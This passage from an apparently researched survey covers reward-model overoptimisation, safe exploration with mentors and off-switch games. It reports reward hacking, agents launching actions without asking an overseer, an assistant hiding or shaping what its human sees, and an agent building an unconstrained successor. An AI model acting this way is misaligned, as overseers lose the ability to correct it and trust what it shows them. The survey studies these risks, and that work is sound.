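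Some of the improvement on GSM8K may come from formatting. The language model was instructed to put its final number after a special marker, but the reward model often gave high scores to long answers that left the marker out. One such answer, which was also wrong, ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model alone and 996th with the penalty. A correct, properly formatted answer to another problem rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, so filtering out badly formatted ones helps even without the reward model.

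When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model's inner layer, accuracy at 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best version of the new method in the same test. The most accurate predictors also led to lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%) than simpler ones (81.3% to 82.2%). The researchers think the more accurate predictors reproduced the reward model's features too well for unfamiliar responses, which made those responses harder to detect.

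Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty helps in a simplified setting. The true reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the response, and the reward model has learned those weights correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant features. All the features follow a normal distribution. If the irrelevant part of the score varies as much as the relevant part, picking the highest-scoring of N responses yields on average only 71% of the best available reward, however large N is. With a suitable penalty on the irrelevant features, the expected shortfall from the best available reward stays below a fixed amount. Since the best available reward keeps growing with N, the share obtained approaches 100%.

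The proof doesn't explain the fall from 79.3% to 71.5%, because in the setting it assumes, more answers never make the choice worse. Accuracy can fall only if the highest scores are more likely to be errors than the merely high ones. This happened in the AI Safety Camp simulations, where some actions had much larger errors than others.

### Rejecting good answers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the most obvious drawback of pessimism. A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava will also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

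Suppose a familiar answer has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate gives scores of 0.8 and 0, so the agent picks the familiar answer. But if the estimates are unbiased and the errors are normally distributed, the unfamiliar answer has a 91% chance of being better, and choosing the familiar one gives up 2.0 in reward on average. That choice may be justified if the remaining 9% of cases include disasters, but not if the worst outcome is dull writing.

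Yu and colleagues' proof rules out this drawback by assuming that the unfamiliar features have no effect on the true reward. In practice, an unusual solution to a maths problem may be unusual because it is clever. Their penalty measures how unfamiliar a response is, so it would be large for such a solution even if the reward model scored it correctly.

Yu and colleagues discuss an earlier approach that keeps the distribution of chosen answers close to what the language model normally produces. This prevents accuracy from falling as the number of answers grows, but they consider it too conservative because it restricts every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it.

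More information can reduce the need for a penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot could best use its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. If Alice says the unfamiliar yellow squares are gold, the robot no longer has to plan for the possibility that they are lava.

### Errors that all the models share

Subtracting disagreement does not correct a mistake that every model makes. If five reward models all overrate bulleted lists by one point, the mean and minimum are both one point too high, and the variance is zero. In the 900/100 example, the familiar option whose hidden flaw raised its estimate to about 2.8 would still score 2.6 after a penalty of two standard errors, well above every option without the flaw.

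Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind, even in ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers that people had compared, but in roughly half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. On the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. On another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Training against individual reward models produced the same trends.

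The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the data. Training moves the policy into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained against it converges to the one that is best for the models' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

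This is a reason to measure distance from the data directly, as Eisenstein and colleagues recommend. The penalty that Yu and colleagues use attempts this, and it might have caught the sudden increase in lists. But it would miss a flaw that is already common in ordinary answers. If a language model routinely sounds more certain than it should and the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, overconfident answers will still resemble ordinary ones.

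### Does conservative training make later reward hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset led to more reward hacking when training later continued against a learned reward. If pessimism about rewards had this effect, that would be a serious objection to using it to prepare a model for further training.

But the study varies how close the policy stays to a reference policy. The researchers first trained three copies of a language model with direct preference optimisation, using β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference. They then trained each copy on the average score of three reward models, with no penalty for disagreement between them. "Conservative" in this study therefore means close to the reference policy, not pessimistic about uncertain rewards.

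Penalising distance from the reference policy can conflict with penalising disagreement among the reward models. If the reference policy often produces a response on which the reward models disagree, the distance penalty does nothing to discourage it, but a disagreement penalty would. A response that the reference policy rarely produces, but that all the reward models score alike, receives a large distance penalty and almost no disagreement penalty.

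The study's evidence about closeness to the reference is also weak. Its measure of damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as β increased, but three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

Sahoo and colleagues' measure of reward hacking can miss damage. They divide the reward models' score and the true accuracy each by its starting value, subtract the second result from the first, and count damage only when the difference is positive. In the run with the lowest β, the difference fell to about −3 million, probably because measured accuracy started at zero. The tiny constant they add to avoid dividing by zero would then turn a later accuracy of 36% into about 3 million. In a run like that, almost any correct answers would hide whatever damage the reward models were causing, so its low total may be poor evidence about reward hacking.

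The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves it more likely to exploit the reward models' mistakes. But the three policies had almost the same entropy before the second stage, between 0.81 and 0.82. Sahoo and colleagues also state that entropy cannot rise as β increases, but the conclusion of their proof is that it cannot fall. The policies with higher β also produced answers closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models disagreed slightly more about those answers.

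Finally, the researchers also made the second-stage penalty for moving away from the starting policy proportional to β. The three runs therefore differed in both stages, and we cannot tell from the results which difference mattered. To test pessimism about rewards, they would need to start several runs from the same policy and vary only the penalty for disagreement between the reward models.

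## Exploring where mistakes cannot be undone

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from an option's estimated reward makes an agent less likely to try unfamiliar options. The size of the penalty should depend on how much harm a mistake can do. A news page that shows a dull article loses a few clicks, but a surgical robot that makes a fatal cut cannot make up for it by operating well afterwards.

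The usual regret guarantees for exploration rules assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. UCB1, for example, begins by trying each option once. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 1 per option and can use what it learned for the rest of the run. But if one of ten options destroys the agent, an agent following UCB1 will try that option within the first ten rounds.

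In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) trace the problem to researchers' usual goal of shrinking the average regret per round towards zero. An agent can meet that goal after any number of mistakes of any size, if enough rounds remain to bring the average back down.

In a decision process, a mistake can also lead into a trap, a part of the environment the agent cannot get out of. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes how researchers usually keep traps from invalidating their guarantees. Some reset the agent to the start after every episode, some assume that it can get from any state to any other, and some compare it only with the best policy from wherever it has ended up, even if that is inside a trap.

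Without an assumption of this kind or some outside help, no agent can guarantee a good result. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and it cannot then undo the choice.

### How a long horizon can justify any finite loss

Suppose that in the earlier +1/−1 example, a bad first trial causes a one-time loss of L instead of 1. Trying the unfamiliar option is then worth 0.4T − 0.6L over T rounds, which is positive whenever T is greater than 1.5L. A loss of 1,000 is worth risking if the agent has more than 1,500 rounds left, and a loss of a million if it has more than 1.5 million. Worse odds only increase the number of rounds needed. If the option has a 1% chance of being good, the agent should try it if T is greater than 99L.

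However large a finite loss is, a long enough future makes risking it on a trial worthwhile for a risk-neutral agent. Discounting limits the loss the agent will risk. With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of +1 rewards is worth 100 in total, so the agent would risk a loss of at most about 67.

A trap is different because the loss it causes grows with the horizon. In the earlier example, the plan with the trap was worth −0.2T, so it gets worse as the number of rounds increases. If the chance of a good outcome were 60%, however, the plan would be worth +0.2T, and a longer horizon would give the agent more reason to accept a 40% chance of permanent loss.

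### The agent that tries everything

Some agents explore so thoroughly that they cannot expect to survive, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved. Their main theorem concerns agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. Let an agent's value be its expected discounted reward from now on, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is that, in every environment a computer program could simulate,

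best possible value from the current situation − agent's value → 0

with probability 1.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, so the agent can never expect near-maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

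"Incapacitated" here means the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with more than some fixed probability. That would not handicap a chess program. But even a pen gives a person such an opportunity, so someone who had lost all of them could do very little.

The proof is by contradiction. For a single action, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent takes some action exactly 50 times in a situation that keeps recurring, and then never again.
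2. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the 51st time, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it cannot tell them apart.
3. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 each time the situation recurs, because one more attempt leads to heaven. The agent never makes that attempt, and its own value stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
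4. The agent must therefore keep taking the action forever. The same holds for longer sequences of actions, including any that has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving N such attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N.

With ε at 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

R-MAX makes a similar assumption about actions it has rarely tried. An agent with the guarantee needs no such rule or bonus, but it must keep acting on the possibility of heaven forever. The theorem applies to the expedition-planning agent that the same three researchers published in 2019. A slightly weaker version applies to a form of Thompson sampling designed for general environments.

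How much this matters for real agents depends on how many possibilities they take seriously. In a discussion of the blog post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection does make the theorem matter less in practice, because an agent that can rule out most environments has far fewer things to try. The theorem also includes no estimate of how long the agent will survive.

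The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent because it can decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a second action that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this time will never come, and a 25% chance that it has already come. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and still receives 0, the probability that the reward will never change to 1 rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up, even though it may be missing out on a reward of 1 per step from then on.

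One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

Bayes-optimality does not make an agent safe, however. As Cohen pointed out in the same discussion, almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so whether the agent avoids a trap depends on its starting beliefs. His advice was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and he recommended letting a person or another trusted party explore instead.

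### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that follows this advice. An overseer, called the mentor, can take over and choose actions for it. When Mentee is not deferring to the mentor, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs and never experiments on its own.

The more Mentee expects to learn from handing control to its mentor, the more likely it is to do so. For every possible length of time, it calculates how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy would likely shift if the mentor took over for that long. In a simple bandit, the expected information from one more pull is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of pulls so far.

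The researchers proved that the probability of deferring falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same situation. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep deferring at some minimum rate, which would require it to gain an infinite amount of information. Once Mentee has learned all it can from the mentor's behaviour, it can predict what following the mentor would earn, and it will do so unless it expects to earn more another way.

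One experiment placed Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed its mentor. It also outperformed Thompson sampling and two other exploring agents, all of which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

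Mentee has to recognise that watching the mentor would change its beliefs, but it does not need to identify danger. Neither does the mentor, who only has to avoid doing anything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think a mentor who could spot and block each risky action would be better still. But in a complicated environment, a mentor who would never carry out a certain dangerous sequence of actions might still fail to recognise it when an agent begins it.

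This protection has a large gap because it covers only Mentee's exploration, which is as safe as its mentor. If Mentee's beliefs generalise badly, its ordinary reward-seeking can still lead it into a trap, even when it confidently expects its action to be the best one.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* explains why good behaviour in training cannot establish that a system will remain safe when conditions change. The 2026 paper defines "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, every safe example was also saferous, so the data cannot show which of the two the system learned.

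A newer design tries to make the agent hand over control when such a condition first fails. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give the agent a prior that allows rewards as low as −L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain and a great deal to lose. If it assigns probability q to receiving −L forever from now on, its value is at most

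1 − (L + 1)q.

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's value falls to −1 or below, which must happen once q reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough. L is an imaginary loss here, so the designers can make it as large as they like, whereas in the earlier calculation it was a real loss that a sufficiently long future could outweigh.

The agent's prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones in which all goes well until a particular event first happens, after which the reward is always −L. Until that event happens, nothing in the agent's experience can refute such an environment. The prior gives the environment more probability if the event is simpler to describe. A situation therefore counts as unfamiliar if a short program reading the agent's history would stop for the first time at that point.

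Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause any given simple event. So if the mentors would never cause a particular simple catastrophe, neither will the agent. But L has to double with every extra bit needed to describe the event, so the guarantee may not cover a catastrophe that takes a long program to describe. The agent also avoids good novelties along with bad ones, which may prevent it from achieving something its mentors never could. No computer can run the design exactly, because the prior is uncomputable. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

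### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted guarantees that do not depend on Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds. In their model, the agent observes an input in each round and then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ be the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all T rounds is then the product

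μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

Multiplying the chances of survival across rounds sets a much stricter standard than averaging regret, because the total extra risk has to approach zero, not just the average. If an agent runs an extra risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds, its average regret falls to zero as T grows, which would satisfy the usual definition of success. But over 10,000 rounds it faces a 1% risk 10,000 times, and its chance of survival is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

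The agent never sees μ, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred. It therefore has to learn entirely from the mentor's answers. To make this possible, Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: if the mentor would take some action in situation x′, taking it in situation x adds at most

c × (distance between x and x′)

to the risk, for some constant c.

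Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. If the agent asks the mentor in only a vanishing share of rounds, its regret approaches 1 in some cases, meaning that it almost certainly does not survive where the mentor certainly would.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in another. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, c is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but together they leave the agent with roughly a one in 77,000 chance of survival.

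The difficulty is that the mentor's policy in this construction is arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of questions can both go to zero if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class meets one of two conditions:

- It has finite Littlestone dimension. A learner who hears the right answer after every guess can then limit itself to a fixed number of mistakes, whatever order the inputs come in.
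- It has finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs the class can label in every possible way, and the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places.

The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" belongs to a class of the second kind. An opponent who chose each distance precisely could make a learner guess wrong forever, but not if the opponent had to leave some randomness in the distances. These are the same conditions under which a learner can succeed when mistakes are harmless. With a mentor and local generalization, the possibility of catastrophe therefore does not rule out learning in these settings.

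The algorithm limits how often the agent is wrong by keeping a weight for each candidate policy and usually following one that has agreed with the mentor so far. It occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep the weights up to date. It also queries the mentor whenever the agent is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen for any nearby earlier input, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

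To recognise an unfamiliar input, this agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant question it has already asked. It does not need c or an explanation of why the inputs are similar. It also does not use a reward estimate, so errors in a learned proxy cannot mislead it, although the mentor's errors still can.

### When a mistake changes everything that follows

The 2025 paper extends this result to decision processes in which the agent must also earn reward, may never be able to return to an earlier state, and gets only one attempt. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, even if it does as well as possible in hell.

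The assumption about similar situations now applies to where actions lead. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar state instead of the current one, the probabilities for the next state can change by at most c times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped sharply above 3 mm, the two spots would have to count as far apart despite their similar sizes.

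The new proof separates two sources of regret. One is taking worse actions than the mentor would, and the other is being in worse states than the mentor would have reached. A mistake that shifts the next state's probabilities by δ can increase regret by up to δ in every remaining round. Over T rounds, regret from worse states is therefore at most about T times the sum of these shifts. If that sum approaches zero, as it does for an agent that meets the stricter standard for avoiding catastrophe, regret grows more slowly than T.

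Earlier guarantees with a mentor and traps required a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, since an agent in the real world will rarely see exactly the same state twice. The price is that the number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both regret and questions grow roughly as

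T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 3% of a million rounds when n, the number of dimensions, is 1, 18% when n is 3, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. At 93%, the agent does little on its own. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

They also acknowledge that the agent has to measure distances perfectly. This amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If the detector placed a dangerous new state close to a familiar one, the agent would not ask for help, and the proof would no longer apply.

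### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to reach. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that cannot ask for help but can always decline to act. In each round, it sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can earn a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited.

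The policy works well at one known point, and its reward changes by at most c per unit of distance. The agent measures unfamiliarity by distance from that point. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

Their first result shows a danger of optimism. If very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. Standard bandit algorithms often start this way, by trying every option.

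Caution cannot always keep regret low. Suppose every input is at distance T, and the policy might either earn 1 everywhere or lose cT − 1 each time. An agent that commits once to find out could lose about as much as the whole run is worth, while one that never commits could miss a reward of T. No algorithm can make its regret grow more slowly than T in both cases.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary at a distance of ln T and always abstains beyond it. Inside, it divides the space into small cells and commits in each one until the cell's average reward plus a margin for uncertainty is negative, which shows that committing there is harmful. The agent is therefore optimistic inside the boundary, where the harm from a mistake is limited, and pessimistic outside it.

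For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than T. One part of the regret comes from learning inside the boundary, and the other equals T times the chance that an input falls outside it. The second part can be large. Under a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values unusually often, about 5% of inputs fall outside the boundary when T is 500,000, and the agent gives up any reward it could have received on them.

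Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with Cauchy inputs and with normally distributed ones. They paired each with a policy that worked everywhere and with one whose reward fell steadily with distance. A standard optimistic algorithm did well in three of the four combinations but failed badly when extreme, unfamiliar inputs were common and the policy did poorly on them. The cautious algorithm did well in all four.

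The cautious algorithm must be given the noise level, the number of rounds, and c, and it relies on observing the true reward after it commits. With a frozen proxy in place of the true reward, it would keep committing in any cell the proxy overrated.

The boundary also moves outwards as T grows, from about 7 for a thousand rounds to about 14 for a million, so an agent with more rounds ahead will test more dangerous inputs. Liaw and Plaut note that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given number of rounds, because any finite loss can be outweighed over a long enough run. They suggest modelling catastrophes as inescapable traps instead.

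## How the same uncertainty can make an agent defer

The agents that Plaut and colleagues designed ask for help because their algorithm contains a rule for when to ask. An agent without such a rule may still leave a decision to a human because it expects the human to choose better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that uncertainty about the reward can make an agent defer in this way, in which case it has no reason to disable its off switch.

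### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to its overseer. The overseer knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot wants the best result for the overseer and moves first. It can

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a reward of U
- switch itself off, for a reward of 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the overseer either allows it, for a reward of U, or switches the robot off, for a reward of 0.

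A rational overseer allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives max(U, 0). Compared with the other two options, the robot gains

- max(U, 0) by waiting instead of switching itself off
- max(U, 0) − U = max(−U, 0) by waiting instead of acting.

Neither gain can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. Its average advantage over the better alternative is the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)], which is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

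The proof uses the same inequality that makes exploration worthwhile, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), but the overseer's decision replaces the trial. In the +1/−1 example, acting for one round has an expected reward of −0.2, and switching off gives 0. Waiting has an expected reward of 0.4, because the overseer allows the action only in the 40% of cases where its reward is +1.

The robot in the lava example expected 0 from crossing, which was equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. If Alice knew the true value and could choose for the robot between crossing and the detour worth −4, it would expect (−4 + 0 + 10)/3 = 2, because she would take the detour only when crossing was worth −10. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to defer to someone who knows the value of crossing.

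An agent gains less from asking when it is more confident, but it still gains something. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers, in which an AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and booking is worth 40 on average while asking is worth 40.5.

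This works only if the overseer's decision depends on U. If a coin toss determined whether the robot could act, waiting in the +1/−1 example would be worth −0.1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly treats a person's request to shut down as a credible signal that changes the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it continues.

### Overseers who make mistakes

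Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

To model an error-prone overseer, they use a formula with the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula for human comparisons:

P(overseer allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

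β measures how prone the overseer is to error. When β is near zero, the overseer is almost always right, and as β grows, the decision gets closer to random. Mistakes are more likely when little is at stake. With β = 1, the overseer in the +1/−1 example makes the right decision 73% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.73 − 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.13. Once β exceeds about 2.5, the overseer is right less than 60% of the time, and the robot should switch itself off.

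Whatever kind of errors the overseer makes, waiting for her decision is better than acting if the expected harm she prevents exceeds the expected benefit she blocks. Waiting is better than switching off if she allows more expected benefit than harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

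If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override).

π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows the action, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's own best guess. The second term is what overrides would cost if they were as random as lightning. The first is the benefit the robot gets because they are not random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

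Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary. With normal beliefs and the error formula above, waiting is best when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

To see why, suppose μ is positive, so the alternative to waiting is acting. The advantage of waiting is then −E[U/(1 + exp(U/β))]. The fraction equals exp(−U/2β) times a function whose values at U and −U cancel. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(−U/2β) lowers its mean by σ²/2β. The advantage is therefore zero when the shifted mean is zero, at μ = σ²/2β. The case of negative μ is symmetric.

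The same quantity, σ²/2β, is the size of both the bonus and the penalty in Hahami and colleagues' formulas, although their β sets how strongly the agent is held to a reference policy. If the two values of β are equal, the robot should wait exactly when the optimistic estimate of the action's value is above zero and the pessimistic estimate is below zero. In these cases an optimist would act and a pessimist would switch off, but a robot that can ask does better than either.

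With σ = 1 and β = 1, the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. With σ = 0.1, as for a self-driving car with little uncertainty about how to drive, the range shrinks to between −0.005 and 0.005.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, because a robot uses its beliefs to decide which action to propose, and one that is too uncertain will propose poor ones. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

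Two agents that would each wait alone may also refuse to wait when paired. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a firm where two agents each control an advertising campaign and one manager can veto both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. If the other campaign is off, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48, so each agent would wait.

When both campaigns are possible, they share one budget, and an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign. Each agent expects that to lose money, so in the only stable outcome both launch without asking. The incentive to wait was already tiny, so a small change could easily remove it. Agrawal and colleagues report the same problem with several other ways of combining the campaigns' values, but prove that it cannot arise when the values are added together.

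### Agents that do not want to ask

Neth challenges the assumption that an agent will value learning what people want, because real agents may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Designers may prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probabilities where it lacks the evidence for exact ones. Such agents sometimes prefer to avoid free information, partly because it might mislead them.

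Real agents can also only approximate Bayesian updating, and an agent that knows this will assign some probability to updating wrongly. According to Neth, however small that probability is, there is some situation in which the agent should turn down free information. The argument does not show that such situations are common.

Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian. Alice might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or speak over a noisy line. Suppose her answer about the hotel is wrong with probability ε, and Rob's range is again −10 to 90. The booking is worth 45 on average if she likes the hotel and −5 if she does not. Asking and obeying is then worth

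0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should not defer if ε is above about 1.2%.

This does not contradict Good's theorem, which applies to an agent that can choose freely after learning Alice's answer. An agent that defers must obey her. At ε = 2%, obeying is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. After hearing "no", Rob would think there was an 84% chance that she really disliked the hotel, but would still book it because the possible gain is nine times the possible loss.

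Rob may be right to ignore unreliable answers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises earlier work by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people make mistakes, an agent with a good model of their preferences can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. Neth accepts that disobeying is reasonable if the agent starts with reasonable beliefs. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

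An agent has much more reason to ask a person when it recognises a possible disaster, even if the person sometimes answers wrongly. If a hotel Alice disliked were worth −100 to her instead of −5, Rob should defer unless her answers were wrong more than about 20% of the time. In Neth's more worrying case, the agent doesn't recognise the possible disaster. It is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, so it carries out the plan without asking.

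### When the agent knows things the overseer does not

The overseer in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study what happens when the overseer and an AI assistant each have information the other lacks.

In their example, the assistant has written code to delete some files. The overseer knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives the following rewards, and not running it gives 0.

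| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the overseer learns nothing about the code. She should refuse on version 1.0, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, because running it is worth +2. The expected reward from always waiting is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the overseer's approval only when the code is modern. She then knows that any code the assistant asks to run is modern, and she agrees only on version 2.0. The expected reward rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. A perfectly rational overseer and an assistant that shares her goal therefore do best here when the assistant sometimes bypasses her.

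The assistant can always wait without any loss if the overseer knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Between these extremes, giving the overseer more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always waits when the overseer can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the expected reward rises from 1 to 1.33.

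If the assistant could tell the human everything it sees, it would not need to bypass her. But Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can share only part of this information sometimes defers to her less than it would if it could share nothing.

Both players want the same thing, so bypassing the overseer is an improvement by the game's measure. Garber and colleagues worry that the game's reward may leave out some of what people value. They also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

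### Influencing what the overseer sees

An assistant that leaves a decision to a human can still influence it by controlling what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever hide information.

Sometimes an assistant has a reason to reveal more. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without error messages, she should not run it, which gives 0. If the assistant turns on error messages first, she runs the experiment only after a success, which gives 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns them on and reveals its own failures.

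Emmons and colleagues found three reasons to hide information:

- *To pass on what the assistant knows.* The human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, but only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If it cannot tell her, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list.
- *To find out what she wants.* The human is choosing between two computers with different processors. The assistant needs to know whether she generally prefers machines built around graphics cards, so it makes one of the two look like such a machine and watches what she picks.
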